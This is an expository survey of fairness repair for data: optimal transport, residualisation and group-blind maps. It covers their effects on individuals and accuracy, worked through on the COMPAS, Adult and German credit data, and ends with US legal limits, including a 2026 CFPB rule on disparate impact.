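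Transport also changes the size of score differences within each group. It stretches the men's scores and compresses the women's, so 10 extra points on the test become 15 for a man and 7.5 for a woman. Under residualisation, they stay 10 for both. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that Dwork and colleagues' compromise ensures both parity and similar treatment within groups. Transport doesn't guarantee similar treatment within groups, because it can widen the differences between similar people even when it preserves their order.

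When several features are repaired at once, there is no single order of individuals to preserve. The closest equivalent is cyclical monotonicity, which means that no exchange of destinations among members of a group would reduce their total squared movement. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, argue for preserving this property to prevent "abrupt transformations that may be unacceptable in practice". They build a smooth map that has this property and can also repair data for new individuals, and they apply it to German credit data.

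Cyclical monotonicity constrains how a repair moves whole records, but it doesn't preserve people's order within each column. Suppose a repair adds half of a person's standardised experience to their standardised income, and half of their standardised income to their standardised experience. This map is cyclically monotone, but someone with slightly more income and much less experience than a colleague in the same group can end up with a lower repaired income than that colleague.

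Parity alone does little to determine how a method treats individuals. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) shows that every model that satisfies parity implicitly matches people in one group with people in the other, and that equally fair models can differ in whom they match. For example, an employer who hires the best 30% of one group and the worst 30% of the other satisfies parity, but matches the strongest candidates in the first group with the weakest in the second. Transport avoids this because it pairs people so that their records move as little as possible.

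Even a careful repair changes many people's outcomes. Johndrow and Lum labelled defendants high-risk if their predicted chance of re-arrest was above 50%:

| Group in the data | High-risk before repair | High-risk after repair |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 47% | 40% |
| Caucasian | 25% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 42% |

These are net changes. If some people in a group move up while others move down, more labels change than the difference between the columns shows.

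### Coin flips and identical records

Random repair can treat people with identical records differently, even within the same group. It can also reverse the order of people with different scores. Suppose two men score 440 and 450, and each independently has a 50% chance of repair. If only the first is repaired, he rises to 535 while the other stays at 450. This happens a quarter of the time. If the probability of repair is λ, the chance of such a reversal is λ(1 − λ), which is highest at λ = ½.

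Johndrow and Lum's random draws cause a similar problem even at full repair, and averaging predictions over 50 repaired datasets only partly fixes it. They use 50 datasets, rather than the ten common in multiple imputation (a related technique for filling in missing data), to limit the effect of chance on individuals. In their yes-or-no example, a person in group 1 with the value 1 has a 75% chance of keeping it in each dataset. Over 50 datasets, the share in which the person keeps it is typically within about 6 percentage points of 75%. Two identical people therefore get similar averaged predictions, but those predictions can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

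Averaging has a more serious drawback for random repair, because the average of a person's randomly repaired values approaches

$$E[\tilde X_\lambda\mid X,S]=(1-\lambda)X+\lambda\,T_S(X),$$

which is exactly the geometric repair. With a fixed linear model, averaging the predictions over enough draws therefore gives the same result as geometric repair. In the K = 10 example with λ = 0.9, S becomes perfectly predictable again. The coin flips that treat identical people differently are also what hides their group, so averaging can't remove the first effect and keep the second.

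*FairPOT* (2025) repairs risk scores by transporting only the top λ share of them, instead of choosing a λ share of people at random. This concentrates the changes where a selective decision is made, but it can create a jump at the edge of the repaired range. Suppose two groups have normal scores with means of 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst moves the top tenth of the higher-scoring group onto the top tenth of the other. A person at the 90th percentile of the higher-scoring group falls from 6.28 to 5.28. That puts them behind 29% of their own group who used to rank below them and whose scores haven't changed. Moving the top tenth of the lower-scoring group up instead would preserve the order within that group.

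### Explaining a repaired value

Residualisation is the easiest repair to explain because the people affected can check the arithmetic, even though they may object to the reason for it. For example, an employer can tell a woman that it subtracted 75 points from her score because women average 150 points more than men.

Quantile repair of one feature finds a person's rank within their group, then assigns the value at that rank in the whole population. Suppose a defendant has three prior arrests, which is more than 60% of defendants of the same race have, and 60% of all defendants have fewer than two. The repaired count is then about two. It measures how unusual the record is for someone of that race, although the defendant has still been arrested three times. Because many people share each count, the exact repaired value may also depend on a random draw.

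People already accept some decisions based on rank within a group. Feldman and colleagues compare their repair to Texas's Top 10% Rule, which admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. Students can easily understand the rule, partly because it ranks them within their school rather than within their race. A race-adjusted arrest count is harder to explain, because the explanation has to mention the defendant's race.

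Joint repair is even harder to explain. In Johndrow and Lum's chain, a 20-year-old with three prior offences can get a higher repaired count than a 50-year-old of the same race with five, because three offences are more unusual at 20 than five are at 50. If the analyst transports whole records instead, the explanation is that the method matched the defendant with someone of another race and moved both records towards each other. Under random repair, the explanation also includes a coin flip.

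A score computed from a repaired record could also puzzle a judge who knows the defendant's real one. Johndrow and Lum call for substantial research on how the format of risk scores affects judges' decisions, including whether judges take "high risk" to mean more danger than it does. They don't test whether judges or defendants understand repaired values.

They suggest a form of partial repair that would be easier to explain. An analyst could adjust only the features that come from subjective or possibly biased processes, such as prior arrests, and leave more objective ones, such as age, unchanged. The agency could then give a specific reason for each adjustment, for instance that police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct. But age also varies with race in their data, so a model could still produce different predictions by race.

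## What repair does to accuracy

Repair removes information from the features, so a model trained on repaired data usually predicts the recorded outcome less accurately. In experiments, the loss has ranged from almost nothing to all of a model's predictive power. Theory gives upper and lower bounds on the loss, but both are too loose to replace a test on the data. Whether the loss matters is disputed, because the recorded outcomes used to measure accuracy may be biased.

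### The most that repair can add to the error

For a yes-or-no outcome, let ηₛ(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for a person in group s with features x. The most accurate classifier that sees both X and S predicts 1 whenever this probability is above ½. Del Barrio and colleagues limit how much error repair can add, in four steps:

1. *Put a price on a changed decision.* If someone has a 60% chance of Y = 1, predicting 1 is wrong 40% of the time and predicting 0 is wrong 60% of the time. Changing the decision therefore costs 0.2, or |2η − 1| in general.
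2. *Apply the old rule to the repaired record.* The decision changes only if η_S(X) and η_S(X̃) lie on opposite sides of ½. In that case η_S(X) is closer to ½ than to η_S(X̃), so the added error is at most 2E|η_S(X) − η_S(X̃)|.
3. *Assume smoothness.* If moving a record by one unit changes η by at most K, the added error is at most 2K·E‖X − X̃‖.
4. *Switch to squared distance.* Replacing the average movement by the root of the mean squared movement D gives a bound of 2√2·K·√D.

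For repair to the barycenter, D is π₀π₁W₂²(μ₀, μ₁), so the result is

$$\text{added error}\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,K\,\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\;W_2(\mu_0,\mu_1).$$

The last line of the preprint's own calculation drops the square root, and a factor of 2 with it. With K = 0.1 and D = 0.25, that line would give 3.5 percentage points, while the correct formula gives 14. (The factor √2 is unnecessary. An average is never larger than the root mean square, so 2K√D is already a valid bound in step 4, and gives 10 points.)

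Step 2 has a more serious problem. The old rule uses S, but a model trained only on repaired features doesn't see S. Suppose X is standard normal in two equally large groups, and the probability that Y = 1 is Φ(x) in group 0 and Φ(−x) in group 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal population below x. The groups already match, so repair moves nobody and the bound is zero. Yet a model that sees only X is wrong half the time, and one that also sees S is wrong a quarter of the time. The bound is safe if η is the same function in both groups. Otherwise it needs an extra term, for instance

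$$4\pi_0\pi_1\,E\,\lvert\eta_0(\tilde X)-\eta_1(\tilde X)\rvert,$$

which need not shrink when the records move less. The barycenter minimises the original bound but not necessarily the sum of the two terms.

Even where the bound holds, the actual increase in error can be much smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have means of 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probability that Y = 1 follows a cumulative normal curve that reaches ½ at 4.5, where its slope is 0.1. Repair then raises the best possible error rate from about 41% to 42%, far less than the bound of 14 percentage points.

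The bound also compares the repaired data with a model that sees S, which many lenders and employers are not allowed to use. Repair can improve accuracy compared with the best model on the raw features alone. Suppose two groups are equally able, but a test underrates everyone in group 0 by one point, so group 0 averages 4 and group 1 averages 5. Y records whether a person is above average in ability. The best model that sees only the raw score is wrong 15% of the time, while a cut-off at 4.5 on the repaired score is always right.

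### The least that parity can cost

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1).

Suppose the base rates in groups 0 and 1 are r₀ and r₁, and the classifier predicts 1 for a share p of each group. It must be wrong about at least a share |p − r₀| of group 0, because the predicted and actual shares differ by that much, and likewise at least |p − r₁| of group 1. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |r₀ − r₁|.

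In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. Under parity, the error rates for men and women therefore sum to at least 19.7 percentage points, so at least one of them is 9.85% or more. The overall error rate can be lower because men make up about two-thirds of the sample. A classifier that was perfect for men and made all its mistakes on women could have an overall error rate as low as 6.4%.

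If the predictions are only approximately fair, the bound falls by the remaining difference in acceptance rates. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for features, in which the errors sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the total variation distance between the groups' repaired features. With a distance of 0.05, the minimum for Adult is 14.7 points. Linear removal can leave the distance close to 1, and then the bound no longer implies any loss of accuracy. The remaining accuracy may come from information about S that the method failed to remove.

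This bound limits the total error, so it says little about how much error repair adds to an imperfect model. Zhao and Gordon's neural network for the Adult data had error rates summing to 27.5 points before they asked for any fairness, well above the minimum of 19.7. They then trained the same network against an adversary that tried to guess gender from its internal features:

| Weight on defeating the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference in acceptance rates |
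|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Most of the disparity disappeared while error rose by less than one point. The highest weight raised error by another 3.5 points but reduced the disparity by only 0.4, which looks more like a failure of training than a necessary effect of reducing the disparity. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed, falling from 11.5 points to 11.2.

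For squared error, there is a limit on the added error itself. The best predictions that use S average r₀ in one group and r₁ in the other. Any model with equal average predictions has to close that gap, which adds at least

$$\pi_0\pi_1\,(r_0-r_1)^2.$$

For Adult, the minimum increase in error is 0.0085. The formula also works for numerical outcomes, with r₀ and r₁ as the groups' average outcomes. In the earlier salary example, where Y = X + S plus noise, the averages are 4 and 6, so the minimum is 1. A regression on residualised features achieves exactly this minimum. Deleting S alone adds only 0.2, so most of the increase comes from removing what the proxy reveals about S.

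A criterion stricter than demographic parity can reduce accuracy more. Generali Lince and colleagues built a simulation to show how much information counterfactual fairness discards. A hidden ability V, uniform between 0 and 1, raises the outcome by V in one group and lowers it by V in the other, and an unrelated feature also affects the outcome. Demographic parity adds 0.25 to the squared error. Counterfactual fairness adds 0.33 because it requires the same prediction for people of equal ability in both groups, and the effects of that ability, V and −V, average to zero. The feature that carries V therefore no longer improves the prediction, and only the unrelated feature does.

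### Race-independent predictions of re-arrest

The Broward County records show how a small overall loss can hide large changes for each group. Journalists at ProPublica assembled them in 2016 to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the score wrongly flagged 45% of African Americans and 24% of Caucasians. Northpointe replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

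Johndrow and Lum repaired all six features in their chain and trained random forests on the repaired data to predict re-arrest within two years. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random defendant who was re-arrested above a random defendant who was not, fell from 0.72 to 0.71 with repair. COMPAS, which also draws on a psychological questionnaire, had an AUC of 0.70 on the same data. Logistic regression gave similar results, and pairwise repair had about the same AUC as joint repair.

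The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off at a 50% predicted chance of re-arrest, repair changed the outcomes for each group considerably:

| Before → after repair | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 47% → 40% | 25% → 39% | 27% → 42% |
| False positive rate | 28% → 23% | 14% → 28% | 15% → 28% |
| False alarms per 100 defendants | 14 → 11 | 9 → 18 | 9 → 18 |
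| Missed re-arrests per 100 defendants | 20 → 23 | 22 → 17 | 19 → 12 |
| Accuracy | 67% → 66% | 69% → 65% | 72% → 70% |
| Re-arrested, among those labelled high risk | 71% → 73% | 64% → 54% | 65% → 58% |

(The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among people without a re-arrest, so it is higher than the number of false alarms per 100 defendants.)

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed re-arrest as the same mistake, so it does not change when one replaces the other. Among African Americans, the model made three fewer false alarms per 100 people and missed three more re-arrests. Among Hispanic defendants, it made nine more false alarms and missed seven fewer re-arrests. Accuracy fell much only for Caucasians, for whom the model made nine more false alarms but missed only five fewer re-arrests. The two mistakes have very different consequences for a defendant, since a false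 alarm may keep someone in jail who would not have been arrested again, while a missed re-arrest may lead to the release of someone who will be.

Whether the repaired model is fairer depends on the measure. False positive rates, which ProPublica had criticised, moved closer together, although they are now higher for Caucasian and Hispanic defendants. But the gap in re-arrest rates among defendants labelled high-risk widened. Before repair, 71% of African Americans and 64% of Caucasians with that label were re-arrested, compared with 73% and 54% after repair.

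Some divergence of this kind is unavoidable. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that equal average scores conflict with calibration whenever groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the outcome. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed rates in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. A group's average calibrated score must therefore equal its base rate. In these data, police re-arrested about 53% of African Americans and 38% of Caucasians, so equal average scores must be too low for the first group, too high for the second, or both. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) also warns that removing demographic information can create new bias.

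### Other experiments with full repair

The loss in accuracy varies a lot between datasets. In their 2014 experiments, Feldman and colleagues measured the loss as a drop in utility, which they defined as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting Y. A utility of 50% is no better than guessing.

On the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, full repair lowered utility from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, with people split into young and old at age 25, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, which left the model with no useful predictive power. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the credit decisions themselves explain the difference. The age split may also have contributed, since they chose it as a potential worst case because earlier work had found the most discrimination there. The data also covered only 1,000 people, so their quantile estimates for the smaller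 age group were rough.

When Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult data for race and gender together, the loss of accuracy was close to the larger of the two separate losses, not their sum. They also report higher accuracy than three earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. Part of that advantage probably came from their classifiers, which weighted the two outcomes equally. Even before repair, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the baseline in the work they compared it with.

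Del Barrio and colleagues' full repairs of the Adult data suggest that flexible models have more to lose:

| Repair of the test records | Error, logistic regression | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Whole records, copies averaged | 21.8% | 22.7% |
| Whole records, split | 20.8% | 20.5% |

Always predicting an income below $50,000 would be wrong about 25% of the time. Before repair, the random forest's error rate was about 8 percentage points lower than that, and even the best repair removed almost half of this advantage. Logistic regression lost less, partly because its advantage was smaller to begin with. Both models were trained on unrepaired records and then applied to repaired ones. A forest trained on repaired data might have done better.

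Repair can also reduce accuracy without improving fairness. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones while protecting people's privacy. Feldman and colleagues' repair sometimes made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse, and it was consistently less effective than reweighing, which changes how much each record counts in training. The benchmark prepared every dataset the same way, which, according to the paper, violated the repair's assumptions.

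### When linear removal costs no accuracy

Linear removal often appears to reduce accuracy very little. He et al. residualised three benchmark datasets and trained five kinds of model on each. For two of the datasets, the table compares the range of the models' accuracies with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome and with the accuracies of five earlier methods for learning fair features.

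| Data | Always guessing | Earlier methods | Residualised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71% | 73–78% | 74–75% |
| Adult, age protected | 75% | 76–84% | 84–85% |

Accuracy on Adult is strong, but the German credit models beat a constant guess by only three or four percentage points. Three models reached 85% on Adult, but the predictions of two of them, the random forest and the support vector machine, still revealed people's ages. Some of those two models' accuracy may therefore have come from the information that residualisation was supposed to remove.

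A more recent experiment makes this explanation much harder to dismiss. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) applied Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover at full strength to eight datasets and used models such as TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table of examples, TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes without further training. One task was to predict from 2018 survey data whether people in Alabama earned over $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute.

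| Treatment | Accuracy in predicting income | Difference in the share of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 14.2 points | 77.2% |
| Linear removal | 81.4% | 26.8 points | 100% |
| Examples limited to people whose gender is hard to guess | 80.1% | 8.9 points | 51.3% |

Linear removal did not reduce accuracy, but it nearly doubled the disparity. The disparity grew because of the leak that Hamdan and colleagues found. TabPFN inferred gender without error from the shifts that residualisation makes, then used it to predict income. It recovered the protected attribute perfectly in all eight datasets, including one where it was correct only 64% of the time before the removal.

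A small loss of accuracy is poor evidence that a linear repair is efficient, because the loss would also be small if the repair had failed to remove the protected attribute S. Accuracy is informative only alongside a test of how well a strong model can predict S from the repaired data.

Kenfack and colleagues recommend residualising only the training data and leaving new people's records unchanged. The model then can't infer gender from the shifts in the new records. Its accuracy in predicting gender fell to 54%, and the income predictions became fairer than without any treatment. But the new records still covary with gender, so this version loses the guarantee of zero covariance, which was the reason for using linear removal.

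*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested CorrelationRemover with three kinds of model and found it most effective with logistic regression, as Fairlearn's developers expected.

### Whether the lost accuracy is a loss

All these figures measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong in a way that depends on S. Suppose 40% of each of two equally large groups re-offend, but police arrest 90% of the re-offenders in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The recorded re-arrest rates are then 36% and 24%. A model that predicted re-offending perfectly would satisfy parity, but it would be scored as wrong about 10% of people, the re-offenders who weren't arrested. The records would instead give a perfect score to a model that predicted arrests and so reproduced the bias in policing.

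Suppose instead that police catch every re-offender, and that 36% of group A and 24% of group B re-offend. The arrest records contain the same two rates as before, but parity now causes real mistakes. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that the error rates of any model satisfying parity average at least 6% across the two groups. Someone who sees only the arrest records can't tell which situation is real.

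The evidence for biased records comes from outside the dataset. Besides the figures on drug arrests, Johndrow and Lum cite studies finding that police disproportionately stopped and searched African Americans, both on foot and in cars. Another study, which controlled for criminal behaviour, found that African Americans were more likely than Caucasians to go to prison. On this view, some Caucasian defendants counted as false positives did re-offend but were never caught, so the doubling of their false positive rate overstates the harm.

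None of this shows how large the bias is in Broward County. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that unbiased processes, most obviously real differences in re-offending, could also produce different arrest rates. They assume equal average risk without evidence for it, because reliable data are lacking. If bias explains only part of the difference in arrest rates, full repair overcorrects, while no repair leaves the bias in place.

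Johndrow and Lum's assumption also weakens the argument from the AUC. If re-arrest is a biased measure, a model that corrects the bias should predict re-arrest somewhat less well, so the small drop from 0.72 to 0.71 is not evidence that the repaired scores are better at predicting crime. They partly concede this, writing that assessing performance against re-arrest is "not especially well motivated", but they report it anyway.

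The problem also arises outside criminal justice. Feldman and colleagues had no record of which firefighters did well after promotion, so they treated the original exam's pass-or-fail results as correct. Any change to who passed then counted as an error, even if the exam measured ability poorly. Income in the Adult data is a more trustworthy outcome, because it is what a person earned, whatever the reasons. A lender who uses a repaired model to estimate a woman's present income will make worse estimates. But if an employer treats income as a measure of talent, the outcome is again questionable, because discrimination may have lowered her pay.

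To settle the dispute, researchers need a second measure of the outcome that works equally well in both groups. For crime, this might be a confidential survey of released defendants, if both groups answer equally honestly. For loans, a bank could approve a random sample of applicants and record who repays. The researchers would then compare the groups' true rates and check whether the raw or the repaired model predicts the second measure better. A few hundred people per group would be enough to distinguish a rate of 40% in both groups from rates of 36% in one and 24% in the other.

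With such data, parity might no longer be the best remedy. In the first policing example, dividing each recorded rate by the share of re-offenders whom police catch gives 40% in both cases (36%/0.9 and 24%/0.6), so an analyst could correct the outcomes directly. Johndrow and Lum say they could have used similar corrections, such as sampling weights or separate thresholds for each group, if local figures on actual offending had been available.

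## Using the protected attribute in order to remove it

Residualisation and standard transport repair require a person's race as an input, even when the aim is to keep race out of a decision. Residualisation subtracts a different amount in each group, and the quantile map uses a person's rank within their own group. If a lender trains a model on repaired scores but feeds it new applicants' raw scores, the original gap between the groups returns. But the lender may not know an applicant's race, and the law may forbid asking for it or using it.

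### Who has to know

Quan Zhou and Jakub Mareček list several obstacles to obtaining the protected attribute in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*. American credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as testing for compliance with fair-lending law. France doesn't record race or ethnicity even in its census. If a bank sent a questionnaire to a hundred thousand customers, few might answer, and some groups might answer less often than others.

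One workaround is to guess S from the other features and repair each record as if the guess were right. For the single feature with group means of 4 and 5, we could guess that everyone above 4.5 belongs to group 1, so the repair subtracts half a point from them and adds half a point to everyone below. Because 31% of the guesses are wrong, the gap between the group means falls only from 1 to 0.62. The repair also moves a person at 4.4 up to 4.9 and a person at 4.6 down to 4.1, which reverses their order. Generali Lince and colleagues report that this approach generally fails to achieve parity.

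Johndrow and Lum accept that somebody has to use S, but they limit who sees it. Developers get only repaired data and send their chosen model's parameters to the agency that runs the risk assessment. The agency repairs each new arrestee's record, and evaluators who also have access to race check the model's accuracy for each group.

The developers must not have access to the transformation, because they could combine it with the raw records to work out everyone's race. For example, a raw score of 6 that becomes 5.5 must belong to someone in group 1. This secrecy is hard to maintain when the raw records are public, as ProPublica's Broward County data are.

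The arrangement guards against prejudiced developers, but it doesn't make the decision blind to race. The agency still gives different repaired records to two defendants whose original records are identical but whose races differ.

### One map for everyone

Zhou and Mareček look for a single random map that treats everyone with the same record alike. Their method needs to know how the features are distributed in each group, but not who belongs to which group. Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of the two groups with value i, and p(i) the share of the whole population. Define

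$$\Delta(i)=\frac{p_1(i)-p_0(i)}{p(i)},$$

which is positive for values that are more common in group 1. If the map moves a share γᵢⱼ of the population from value i to value j, the groups' new distributions differ at j by

$$P(\tilde X=j\mid S=1)-P(\tilde X=j\mid S=0)=\sum_i\gamma_{ij}\,\Delta(i).$$

Full repair requires this sum to be zero for every j. At each destination, people coming from values typical of group 1 must balance people coming from values typical of group 0. Some map always satisfies this condition, because the analyst can give everyone a fresh random draw from the target distribution. Among the maps that satisfy it, the algorithm minimizes total movement plus an entropy term that makes the problem easier to solve.

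Repairing data without S can be much more destructive than ordinary transport. Zhou and Mareček illustrate their condition with the same proportions as Johndrow and Lum's yes-or-no example, in which a third of one group and two-thirds of the other have the value 1. With S, the repair changes one value in six and keeps a correlation of 2/3 between old and new values. Without S, the only way to balance the groups is to set everyone's value by tossing a fair coin, which changes half the values and leaves no correlation.

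Features with more values allow more maps, but the ones that work can give strange results. If one group has higher values at every rank, no map that keeps people in the same order can make the groups identical, unless it gives everyone the same value. If the groups are normally distributed with equal variances and means of 4 and 5, one map that works replaces each value with its distance from 4.5. An employer would then learn how far an applicant's score is from 4.5, but not whether it is above or below.

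The group distributions can come from a census, or from data that a company and a regulator collect together in a "regulatory sandbox". Zhou and Mareček assume that the data to be repaired are an unbiased sample of the population these distributions describe. This is doubtful for a bank, since the people who apply for loans are not a random sample of a country. An analyst can partly check the assumption by testing whether the overall distribution in the bank's data is a weighted average of the two group distributions, but a biased sample can still pass this test. The method also handles only one protected attribute with two groups.

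Zhou and Mareček tested the map on the Adult and COMPAS data with random forests. They repaired only features for which the total variation distance between the groups exceeded 0.1. In the Adult data, these features were education and working hours for race, and age and working hours for gender. In the 6,172 COMPAS records, these features were the number of prior offences and whether the defendant was over 45.

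When allowed to leave small differences, the map brought the disparate impact ratio closer to 1 with a fairly small loss of accuracy. It did about as well as an older method that learns fair features from data labelled with S and Y, and its results varied less. Repair to the barycenter, which uses S, made the groups' features almost identical but lost more accuracy on the Adult data.

The map worked less well for gender than for race. Zhou and Mareček trace this to education, which they had not repaired because the distance between its distributions for men and women was only 0.07. The forest relied on education more than three times as much as on working hours. When they dropped working hours from the data and repaired education and age, the average ratio improved and accuracy fell. An analyst who repairs only some features should therefore consider both how much each feature differs between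 groups and how much the model uses it.

These results are weaker evidence for the method than they first appear, because Zhou and Mareček had no outside population figures and calculated the group distributions from the S labels in the same datasets. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when a census and a company's records disagree.

They also split each person into weighted copies, averaged the forest's predictions over the copies, and gave a positive prediction to anyone whose average reached 0.05. That average depends on the person's original record, so even a perfect map would not guarantee parity in the final decisions. Johndrow and Lum's averaged predictions have the same weakness.

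### Predictions without S

An employer who needs only one prediction can do better, because only that prediction has to satisfy parity. Generali Lince and colleagues study models that use S for fitting but never see it for new people. They build on a 2024 result by Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher, which uses the same balance condition as the group-blind map. By Bayes' rule, Δ can also be written as

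$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(S=1\mid X=x)}{\pi_1}-\frac{P(S=0\mid X=x)}{\pi_0}.$$

A prediction f(X) satisfies parity when Δ averages zero among people who get the same prediction. The best model therefore has to give the same prediction to some people who look like members of group 1 and some who look like members of group 0.

Suppose the groups are equally large. A person whose features suggest a 95% chance of being in group 1 has Δ = 1.8, and a person with a 35% chance has Δ = −0.6. It takes three of the second kind to balance one of the first. If the most accurate predictions are 5 for the first kind and 4 for the second, the least costly common prediction is the average of one 5 and three 4s, which is 4.25. In general, for two people with best predictions h₁ and h₂ and values d₁ and d₂ of Δ, the common prediction and the cost of matching them are

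$$y=\frac{|d_2|\,h_1+|d_1|\,h_2}{|d_1|+|d_2|},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{(h_1-h_2)^2}{|d_1|+|d_2|}.$$

Optimal transport then matches everyone with Δ above zero to people with Δ below zero in the way that minimizes the transport objective. If the analyst penalizes the remaining difference with weight λ instead of eliminating it, each matched gap shrinks to 1/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)) of its original size. The gap shrinks least between people whose group is hard to predict from their features.

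The algorithm has four steps:

1. On records that include S, estimate the best prediction η(x) and the probability of belonging to each group.
2. Compute Δ for each record, and solve the matching problem.
3. Calculate a fair prediction for each record from its matches.
4. Fit a regression that predicts these fair values from η and Δ.

For a new person, the model needs only the ordinary features, but it uses them to estimate the person's group, since Δ is one of its two inputs.

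Withholding S costs accuracy in two ways. The first is that S may itself help to predict Y, as in the earlier example where X raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. The second is that the model has to correct for a characteristic that it can only estimate. Any prediction that satisfies parity has zero covariance with S, so parity adds at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\eta(X),S)^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(S=1\mid X)\big)}$$

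to the squared error. If the model can see S, the denominator is Var(S), which is larger unless the features determine S exactly.

Suppose the employer predicts output from a test score with group means of 4 and 5. Parity adds 0.25 to the squared error if the predictor uses S, and at least 1.22 if it doesn't. Predicting 4.5 for everyone adds 1.25, so under parity, using the score without S reduces the error by at most 0.03.

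Now let the employer also see height, which has no effect on output but differs between the groups by two standard deviations. The minimum drops to 0.40, and a simple formula reaches exact parity for 0.45. If the higher-scoring group is also the taller one, and h is the number of standard deviations by which a person's height exceeds the overall average, the formula is

$$f=4.5+0.8\,(\text{score}-4.5)-0.4\,h.$$

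The employer marks tall applicants down because height indicates their group. If two people both score 5, the blind formula gives 4.5 to a tall member of the lower-scoring group (h = 1) and 5.3 to a short member of the higher-scoring group (h = −1). A repair that used their groups would give them 5.5 and 4.5 respectively. The blind formula equalises the groups by raising the scores of people who resemble the lower-scoring group, whether or not they belong to it.

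In experiments on law-school grades and crime in American communities, Generali Lince and colleagues' blind method came close to the accuracy and parity of the version that sees S. The features presumably revealed the group fairly well, since the crime data include 128 of them for each community. Repairing predictions with a guessed S did worse than the blind method, and on the crime data it also did worse than an earlier blind method. A company with an error-prone record of S can add it as another feature, and the loss of accuracy then falls between that of the blind method and that of the version that sees S.

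### The American ban on adjusting test scores

American employers may not adjust employment test scores, use "different cutoff scores" or otherwise change test results because of a person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011, title 42, section 2000e-2(l)).

Congress passed this ban in 1991 to stop a practice that closely resembles quantile repair. The US Employment Service tested job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery and converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's group (black, Hispanic or other). It then sent employers the percentiles without identifying the applicant's group. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, which predates the ban, a black applicant with 283 points and a white applicant with 327 could both be at the 70th percentile. Converting scores to percentiles within each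 group is the first step of the quantile map. The second step gives everyone at the same percentile the same new score, which changes the scale without changing how applicants rank.

The words "different cutoff scores" also matter for methods that change predictions. Applying the quantile map to one continuous score and then using a single cutoff selects the same people as using a separate cutoff for each group on the original scores. The same holds for the adjusted prediction g*. If a model's output counts as the result of an employment test, an employer probably can't avoid the ban by adjusting that output instead of the model's inputs. The ban doesn't apply to loans or bail.

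### Disparate-impact rules since 2025

An employer or lender who leaves proxies in the data can still face a disparate-impact claim. In April 2025, however, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can change their rules and stop bringing cases.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The agency published it in April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule replaced wording from 1977 that recognised an "effects test" for lenders. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, and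 instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's text, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The agency finds no language in it about the effects of a lender's conduct, which the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. Opponents reply that Congress intended an effects test. A 1976 Senate report says courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and names *Griggs* as a guide. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

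The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Lenders also face other laws. In 2015, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In employment, private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII.

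The CFPB has also ended one lawful use of S. Lenders could previously reserve special-purpose credit programmes for people who shared a characteristic such as race, if those people would probably not have got credit on ordinary terms. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule means lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex for this purpose.

Together these changes reduce the legal pressure on an American lender to repair data, but not the risk that a court would treat a repair that uses race as intentional discrimination.

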